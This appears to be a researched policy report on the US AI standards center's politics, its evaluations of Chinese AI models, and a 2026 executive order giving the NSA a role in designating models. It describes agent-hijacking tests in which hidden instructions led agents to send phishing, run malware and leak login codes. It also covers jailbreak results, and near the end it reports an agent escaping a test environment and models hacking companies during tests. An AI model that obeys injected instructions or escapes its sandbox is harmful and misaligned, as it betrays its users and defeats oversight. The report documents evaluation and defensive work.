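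CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that the institute and the national laboratories should "continue their work" on testing models for chemical and biological risks with classified data. That work built on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. The word "continue" implies that the laboratories had already begun to give the institute something it could not have produced alone. That would make this a better example of patronage than anything TRAINS has disclosed. An official deciding whether to close the institute might have heard about this work.

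The institute's defenders also relied heavily on security arguments. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the cuts would cost the country "the eyes and ears we need" to spot nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called them "a gift to China". Before the renaming, Brookings published a proposal to keep the institute and focus it on "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety, which is close to the mission Lutnick later gave it.

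But none of these people spoke for a security agency. No defense or intelligence official seems to have defended the institute in public before the June announcement, even in the two weeks between the reports of mass firings and the actual cut, when support would have been most useful. Officials at the NSA or the Energy Department may have helped in private, but the institute's allies didn't mention any such support, though they had good reason to publicize it.

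The tasks that Lutnick and the White House added also suggest that security agencies did not save the institute for their own purposes. The NSA would benefit from a search for backdoors in Chinese models, but it has much less use for a civilian office that argues against foreign regulation, promotes American standards or checks whether a chatbot repeats Communist Party slogans. The new tasks look more like the administration's political priorities than the security agencies' needs, though some happened to suit the agencies.

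### Companies, Congress and the new leadership

According to the Senate Commerce Committee, more than 45 organizations, including technology companies and safety advocates, asked the Senate in 2024 to make the institute permanent, warning that the US could otherwise lose its lead in AI metrics and standards to other countries. Meyer noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to work with the institute, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not. Musk's team was responsible for many of the 2025 cuts.

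Trade groups tried again on 10 March 2025, when they and two AI policy groups wrote to Lutnick that downsizing NIST would damage American leadership in AI. In their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), they reminded him that NIST's AI work had begun under Trump's first administration, and accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". They did not mention the AI Safety Institute, though one signatory, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had backed it by name the week before in a separate letter to Lutnick and the White House adviser David Sacks.

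The joint letter came a week after the March cut, so it cannot explain why that cut was small, but it might have influenced the June decision. In the letter, industry offered Lutnick a security framing three months before he adopted one, so the framing need not have come from the security agencies.

Congress influenced the outcome less than the number of sympathetic members would suggest. The 2024 bill from Cantwell and Young to write the institute into law did not pass, although its Republican cosponsors included Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Cantwell did get Lutnick to promise cooperation on a new bill, which may have made it awkward for him to close the institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* lists further support, including bills in both chambers and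 a letter from the House China Committee. These concern the center under its new name, so they probably came too late to influence the renaming, though they may have helped the center afterward.

The new leadership's views are the simplest explanation for the institute's survival. Lutnick praised NIST's AI expertise three weeks before anyone reported the planned layoffs. Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee for White House science adviser, had worked on the first Trump administration's AI policy, which gave NIST its role in AI standards. After his February hearing, he told Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee in written answers that he supported standards and testing for the most advanced models, provided they did not impose excessive burdens. He would not promise to oppose the firings, saying his office had no say over other agencies' hiring. Both men wanted the US to set the world's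 standards and stay ahead of China. NIST had a small team that could help with both, and closing it would have saved little money.

This explanation also accounts for the foreign models, the backdoors and the resistance to foreign regulation, which support from security agencies explains much less well. It is incomplete, because Lutnick could have admired NIST and still closed an office he associated with Biden. Pressure from companies, and perhaps private advice from the Energy Department, may have made renaming the office seem better than closing it. But he would probably have kept it even if no security agency had said anything.

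## US government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first major report on foreign AI less than four months after Lutnick gave it the job of assessing foreign systems. The report, dated 30 September 2025, covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI has since assessed several other Chinese models.

Most of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. CAISI could therefore test them on its own machines without asking anyone in China for access.

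### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies, which NIST did not name.

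The best US model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks". In a later report, CAISI set out many of the scores, which show how much the result depends on the choice of US model:

| Benchmark (% correct) | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
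| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

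GPT-5 beats V3.1 on all eight, but V3.1 beats Opus 4 on three. V3.1 also beats gpt-oss, the only one of the four US models that people can download, on everything except hacking. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could have chosen DeepSeek based on these scores.

"Over 20%" fits the gap on the software test, where Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, but it understates the gap on the hacking tests. On each of those, the best US model solved over 80% more.

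NIST announced that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance, across 13 benchmarks. That model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). So DeepSeek performed worse than GPT-5 and cost more than a smaller model. This price comparison is legitimate, because a buyer who is happy with V3.1's performance would look for the cheapest equivalent. But a comparison with GPT-5 would probably have made DeepSeek look cheap.

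### The security tests

Agent hijacking is an attack on an AI system that acts for a user, for example by reading and answering email. The attacker hides an instruction in a message, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. CAISI tested agents in a simulated environment and found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

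The ratio of DeepSeek's hijacking rate to that of US models is sensitive to small changes in the lower number. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one test an R1 model tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, against 4% for US models. The ratio is about nine, but it would have been twelve if the US figure had been 3%. In another test, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading US model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, so a ratio can't be calculated. The percentages are more informative, and they leave little doubt that the DeepSeek agents were much easier to hijack.

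The US models were also vulnerable. NIST had explained in earlier work on hijacking that results depend on which attacks the testers try. NIST also reported that attackers in a public contest found at least one successful attack against each of 13 frontier models.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and phrases a request to get around the model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

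### How "four times as many" narratives came about

CAISI also tested whether the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the US models did.

The testers put 190 open-ended questions to the models about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. According to Ticong, V3.1 gave answers in line with misleading party narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, while the US models did so 2 to 3% of the time. If these are simply shares of the 190 answers, the counts are roughly:

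- V3.1 in Chinese: 23 answers
- V3.1 in English: 9 or 10 answers
- a US model: 4 to 6 answers

In Chinese, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives four to six times as often as the US models. In English it did so about twice as often, a difference of about five answers out of 190, which could easily be chance. NIST's figure of four may average several DeepSeek models, but for V3.1 only the questions asked in Chinese produce a ratio that high. American readers of the announcement would mostly use the model in English and see a much smaller effect.

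CAISI called DeepSeek's R1-0528 the most censored PRC model it had tested, and the finding is probably right. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had already cited data from a nonprofit, SpeechMap.ai, showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled release up to then. The model often answered sensitive questions with stock government phrases. Because CAISI ran downloaded copies, the censorship must be in the model itself, not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

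The last finding was that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but R1 came out that month, so the starting point was low. Ticong's comparison with a US open-weight model is more useful. In its first four weeks, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the US model received in its first month.

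### The commerce secretary's version

NIST put a statement from Lutnick in the second paragraph of its announcement, ahead of the detailed results. He credited Trump's AI Action Plan and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

The evaluation supports some of this. "Trailing far behind" is fair for hacking, but V3.1 was less than a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro. "Dangerous" is a reasonable warning for a company considering giving a DeepSeek agent access to its email. But CAISI tested models from one Chinese company and no other foreign models, so it had no basis for a conclusion about foreign AI in general. It also did not study the effects of depending on another country's models, which is presumably what "shortsighted" refers to.

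CAISI's wording was more careful than Secretary Lutnick's. It wrote that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Most people who heard about the evaluation probably heard Lutnick's version too, and CAISI could not stop him from adding it.

### The series after DeepSeek

The later reports were shorter and more technical, at least until the 21-page one on GLM-5.2.

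| Model | Published | Main finding on capability | Censorship results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | Best PRC model so far, modestly better than V3.1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | No |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | No |
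| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | 23 July 2026 | Well behind the best US models at hacking | No |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, especially in hacking, but the scores are more mixed. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, while Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On the SMT mathematics test, Kimi scored 93.1%, higher than any US model in the comparison.

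The report also compared early downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own first month, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. gpt-oss must therefore have had about twice as many early downloads as R1, which doesn't fit well with the alarm over Chinese adoption.

**DeepSeek V4 Pro.** By May 2026 the center had a new way of summarizing its results, which it borrowed from the scoring of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability, θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

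p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

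DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with US models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Since models may have learned the public tests, CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to new work. CAISI also wrote that it chose its benchmarks in advance, which would prevent it from picking those on which DeepSeek did badly.

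The cost comparison favored DeepSeek this time. CAISI looked for US models that were about as good as V4 Pro and not much more expensive per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI stated in the heading for this result that DeepSeek cost less.

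CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It rates the model's overall ability as on par with GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability as on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old.

GLM-5.2's security results differed sharply from DeepSeek's. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model in each situation, and measured how often it succeeded on fresh examples. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept generating new attacks eventually succeeded, though it took longer than it did against other open-weight models and less time than against the closed US models.

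GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build a working attack on a known software flaw without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other PRC models. CAISI noted that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results only show how easy it is to misuse the model by prompting.

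The center tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI before Moonshot released the weights, and published the results within a week of the model's launch. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers only hacking, using a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome lets the attacker run any code they like. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's true success rate is probably below about 7%, so this large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

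The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest models. These numbers are less reliable, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would score one or zero out of ten about 5% of the time. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

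NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Z.ai first restricted the model to selected security partners and reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later tested GLM-5.3 and found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

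### How far behind are Chinese models?

Other testers provide a check on CAISI's estimates. UK AISI, using its own tests, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies that GLM-5.2 trails that model by about four months and the leading models by somewhat more.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. That figure and a lag of several months can both be true, because an average over many easy tests will produce a small gap even when a few hard tests produce a large one. On the SMT mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%, because the test had become too easy to separate them. On the harder PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

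Some evidence also suggests that CAISI's ranking does not hold for all kinds of hacking. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) describes a security firm's private test based on flaws the firm had found itself, including one that let it take over accounts at a major American bank. The older GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on this test, whereas CAISI later rated the newer GLM-5.2 as only about equal to Opus 4.6. This was one firm's test, but it resembles real work more closely than a mock network does.

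Even CAISI's own scores vary with the setup. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the report on that model and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 six days later. The difference is small but larger than the first report's margin of error would suggest.

### The missing censorship results

In August 2026, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. CAISI's own publications support these reports.

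The last evaluation to report such results, of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, used a larger set of questions than the DeepSeek report. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. This finding was more useful than the DeepSeek report's main finding because it showed that a model's political answers can depend on the language of the question.

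The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have no censorship results. The Kimi K3 report probably omits them because the two institutes had only a few days and limited access. CAISI gave no reason for omitting them from the other two reports, which covered a wide range of subjects, although it already had the censorship questions.

The change was already visible in the V4 Pro report of 1 May, before the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments in June 2026. It doesn't seem to reflect a new mission either, since NIST still assigns the center to assess "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to publish censorship findings only "as appropriate", so it may have kept testing for censorship without publishing the results.

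The reports kept the tests of hacking, dangerous biology and the hijacking of agents, which are close to what a security agency would want. There is no evidence that such agencies asked for the rest to be removed. A small staff with new models to test every few weeks might have made the same choice. The removed tests were also easy to accuse of political bias, and technical staff may have been glad to stop publishing them. The public lost the only regular US government measurement of censorship in Chinese models, although publishing these percentages would not help anyone build a weapon.

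### Criticisms of the method and the framing

The most detailed attack on the DeepSeek report was Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the report industrial policy to protect American companies and a political hit piece disguised as science. Hartford develops open models, including Dolphin, a family of models that do not refuse requests. He therefore has a stake in the dispute, but several of his complaints deserve an answer.

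Hartford's main point is that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or data theft. A downloaded model sends nothing to China, as anyone can confirm by watching the network traffic. Only people who use DeepSeek's own app or service send their data there, and Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately conflating the two.

Hartford is right that the evaluation contains no evidence of espionage, though some readers of Lutnick's statement may have thought it did. But CAISI's results apply to the same downloaded models that Hartford considers safe, and hijacking does not require a model to contact China. If a company runs DeepSeek on its own server and connects it to email, a criminal anywhere can send a message that tricks the agent into giving up passwords. The network test would not detect that weakness in advance.

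Critics also complain that CAISI used secret benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. This is a real drawback, but the V4 Pro results show why testers accept it, since the largest gaps appeared on tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. CAISI has reduced the problem by describing its private tests and by reproducing some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running their models correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

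Hartford also asks why CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. CAISI included gpt-oss, but one model is not enough to show whether weak safeguards were specific to Chinese models or common among open models. Nine months later, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, resisted every public hijacking attack, which suggests that neither explanation is complete.

In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI treated safeguards differently for US and Chinese models. It tested the US models as the public gets them, with any filters the developer runs around the model. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because that is how people would run them on their own machines. This is a sensible way to compare what customers would use, but it is less informative about which developer trained the safer model. CAISI also warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services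 might give different results.

For the capability tests, CAISI used US models with their outer filters switched off. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but few hackers can get such a version of GPT-5.5, while any of them can download GLM-5.2. The gap between American and Chinese models is therefore smaller for attackers than it is in CAISI's charts.

Hartford's complaint that CAISI never tested American models for American bias is harder to answer. CAISI included US models in its censorship tests but counted only Chinese narratives, so a model that repeated the US government's account of a disputed event would have received a perfect score. The White House had not asked CAISI to look for anything else.

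### What the work earns the center, and its name for neutrality

These evaluations gave Lutnick good news about American industry to publicize. He called the DeepSeek report "groundbreaking", and when the Kimi K3 results came out he posted that they showed America was still in the lead. A commerce secretary has little reason to close an office that regularly supplies him with such news. Members of Congress who worry about China also have a reason to defend the office. The House Democrats complained in their letter that it was publishing too little about Chinese models.

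CAISI also seems to have had more freedom to publish this work than the rest of its testing. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and published it on 17 July (CAISI 2026). The Kimi K3 report followed six days later. Both appeared after the June order to stop publishing, so either the order did not cover PRC models or someone made exceptions for them. In either case, the protection would have covered only this kind of work, not the center as a whole.

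Little of this looks like patronage by security agencies. The White House ordered the evaluations, and the commerce secretary promoted them. Most of the outside help that CAISI has named came from universities and UK AISI. One test used challenges from Arizona State University's hacking platform, and Carnegie Mellon built another. Unnamed federal agencies helped with the private benchmarks. These may have included the NSA or the Energy Department, whose support would be hard to see from outside. But the political benefit came from the rivalry with China, and CAISI could have gained it without any agency's help.

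That benefit makes it harder for the center to be neutral. The center depends on the commerce secretary for its existence and on American developers for voluntary access to their models, and its mission includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. It would find it awkward to publish a report showing that a Chinese model was better than the American ones.

CAISI's measurements have held up fairly well so far. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. Neither finding helped Lutnick's argument. The British estimates are close to CAISI's. No critic has shown that its main numbers are wrong, as opposed to selective or badly framed.

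The choice of what to measure is much less neutral. CAISI publishes reports about Chinese models and uses American ones as the standard of comparison, so readers learn about GPT-5.5's weaknesses only through comparisons with GLM-5.2. A Brazilian hospital choosing between the two could rely on most of CAISI's scores, but it would also want to know what CAISI found in its unpublished tests of GPT-5.5.

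## The 2026 executive order that put the NSA in charge of designating models

An American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did the most to change US testing policy in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A flaw like this helps whoever acts on it first. A network's owner can use the model to find and patch it, but a criminal can use the same model to break in. Anthropic therefore held Mythos Preview back from the public and gave selected organizations early access. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank whose researchers annotated the resulting order line by line, noted that even Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which are among the closest US intelligence allies, got access only in the first week of June.

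On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which extends the idea of a head start for defenders to future models. It also lets the NSA director decide which models qualify.

### The signing ceremony that Trump called off

Trump had planned to sign the order twelve days earlier. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to an Oval Office ceremony the next afternoon, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump postponed the signing on the day of the ceremony. He was reportedly concerned that the order would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Michelle Nie of CNAS wrote that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had reportedly talked him out of signing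 at the last minute, even though the leading companies had already reviewed the text.

Some of Trump's allies wanted more oversight. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions a letter in which Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged him to sign the order and called for closer government scrutiny of "potentially dangerous" models.

Politico obtained the draft and published it on 22 May. Its report, *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026), described the order as a response to fears that products from companies such as Anthropic could enable devastating cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

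Under the draft order, developers would have shared their models with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump cut this to 30 days after some people in the industry complained that 90 would disrupt their schedules. The draft also named NIST among the agencies that would define which models the program covers, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The signed order mentions NIST's director only as the person through whom the commerce secretary gives advice.

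Little else changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the draft and the final order nearly identical, and PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* shows that the draft already included the help for rural hospitals and community banks. CyberScoop also reported that the NSA would run the classified evaluations under the draft. So the last-minute phone calls probably won the companies a shorter review, but officials had already decided to put the NSA in charge.

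### Who writes the test and who decides

The testing program is in section 3 of the order, which the White House published in full. It gives the treasury secretary, the NSA director (acting for the Department of War) and the CISA director (acting for Homeland Security) 60 days to write two things.

They first write a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests and scoring rules. It measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold a model must pass to be a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term further, so the public cannot work out which models count.

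The second is a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company could:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company releases it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

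The three officials must consult other officials while they write, and the NSA director must consult a slightly different group about designations. The table compares the two lists.

| Official or department | Benchmark and framework | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Co-author | Decides |
| CISA director | Co-author | Consulted |
| Treasury secretary | Co-author | Not named |
| National Cyber Director (the White House's cybersecurity chief) | Consulted | Consulted |
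| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce secretary, through NIST's director | Consulted | Not named |
| Others in the Department of War | Not named separately | Consulted "as appropriate" |

Commerce therefore has a say in how the test works but no guaranteed say in whether a particular model passes. The order does not mention CAISI, though the agencies establishing the evaluation process may coordinate with others "as appropriate" and so could invite the center's staff to help. Some early coverage gave NIST a larger role than the order does. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) listed it among the agencies that would establish the process, but under the order it is only consulted.

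The order's wording on designation is also less clear than most summaries of it. One sentence calls for determining "the threshold at which" a model becomes covered, and the next assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, and the order leaves open who checks each model against it. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and most other commentaries say the director designates individual models. The drafters probably intended this, since developers can ask about particular models and somebody has to answer. On either reading, the order does not include Commerce among those the director consults.

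The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, as Just Security pointed out, though many people also misread them as coming before the public release. The order has no rule about how long the partners keep the model to themselves. The developer and the government could agree to extend the government's access or to never release the model widely.

The White House specified that section 3 does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and a company can ignore the whole program without violating the order.

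### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software makers on 1 June 2027 and to the public on 1 July.

1. In April the company asks the government whether the model is covered. It could have kept quiet.
2. Government testers run the classified benchmark. Suppose part of it is a mock company network containing flaws that the NSA knows about and the public doesn't. The model finds several of them and takes over the network in most attempts.
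3. The NSA director consults the officials on the list and designates the model. The company's engineers may not learn how close the model came to the threshold, because most of them have no security clearance. The government shares assessments with developers only "as appropriate".
4. The company gives the government access from 2 May at the earliest, under rules meant to protect its trade secrets. The order leaves open which tests the government runs during these 30 days, and which agencies take part.
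5. The company and the government choose the partners together. There are no published criteria, so a bank that fails to get on the list has no way of showing that it should have.
6. The partners get the model on 1 June and start looking for flaws in their own systems. A month later everyone else gets it, including people who want to attack those systems.

A model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping people grow dangerous viruses would never become a covered model, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. To test it, the government would have to rely on the center's own agreements with developers.

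James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that the order covers only models that a company plans to release. He thought it might push companies to keep more of their models for internal uses, such as their own research.

Chilukuri noted that the order offers no way to resolve the dispute if the company thinks its model falls below the threshold and the NSA disagrees. If testers find something alarming on day 20, they can ask the company to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release on 1 June.

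The program is voluntary in law, but the company would probably listen to the NSA because the government has other ways to punish a developer that stays out. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, a label that followed its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for lawmakers, mentions that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that had seen this would not assume it could refuse the NSA without consequences.

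### The June memorandum and the August framework

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies are to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". They must also make sure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

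The memorandum gives the NSA a second way to work with developers. It directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to cooperate with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The NSA does this through its AI Security Center (now the Super Intelligence Security Center), and the cooperation can include joint testing and research. These officials must consult the president's science adviser. The Congressional Research Service does not mention any role for the Commerce Department.

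In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had been the main go-between with the companies. Now that the NSA could test models as a designator, a customer and a security partner, it no longer depended on the center for access, though it may still have wanted the center's technical advice.

The 60-day deadline for writing the benchmark and the framework passed on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalized the tests. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

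By then officials had concerns besides Mythos. In the preceding days Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the new tests on 4 August.

On 10 September, more than a month later, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a published benchmark would soon be useless. But the framework is also supposed to contain the terms on which companies share their models, and publishing who may see a model, for how long and under what protections would not reveal how to hack anything.

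In late August the NSA's deputy director said publicly that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the program, DiMolfetta reported. Access to all models would go well beyond the order, which provides for access only to covered models. Wider access makes some sense because the agency has to determine which models are covered, and nobody can tell whether a model passes a threshold without testing it. It would also make the NSA the default tester for the whole industry, a role closer to the one the center's founders had in mind for a civilian body.

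The Congressional Research Service raised a practical problem that may matter as much. The order came with no new money and left unclear who would do the technical work of building the benchmark. CISA, which shared responsibility for the benchmark with the NSA and the Treasury, had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to Nie, and the president's budget proposed cutting its funding by another $707 million. The Treasury is not known for expertise in testing AI models. If both agencies were short of testers, the NSA probably did most of the work or asked the center for help, but there is no public evidence showing which.

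### The September accord and the October task force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, the companies agree that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

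- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that hears from all of them and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord is broader than section 3 because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. It also covers models that break into systems on their own, which the executive order does not mention. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text allows for later laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).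 Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

As a government body that has tested dozens of models, the center would be an obvious candidate for the external evaluator, but neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions any role for it. A company could hire a private firm instead. If most do, the NSA will be doing the secret part of the center's job and commercial auditors will be doing some of the rest.

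The same day, Trump signed a separate order renaming AI "super intelligence", which does not affect who tests models. It gave the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A broader or narrower definition could eventually affect programs that depend on the statute, but section 3 depends on a secret threshold instead.

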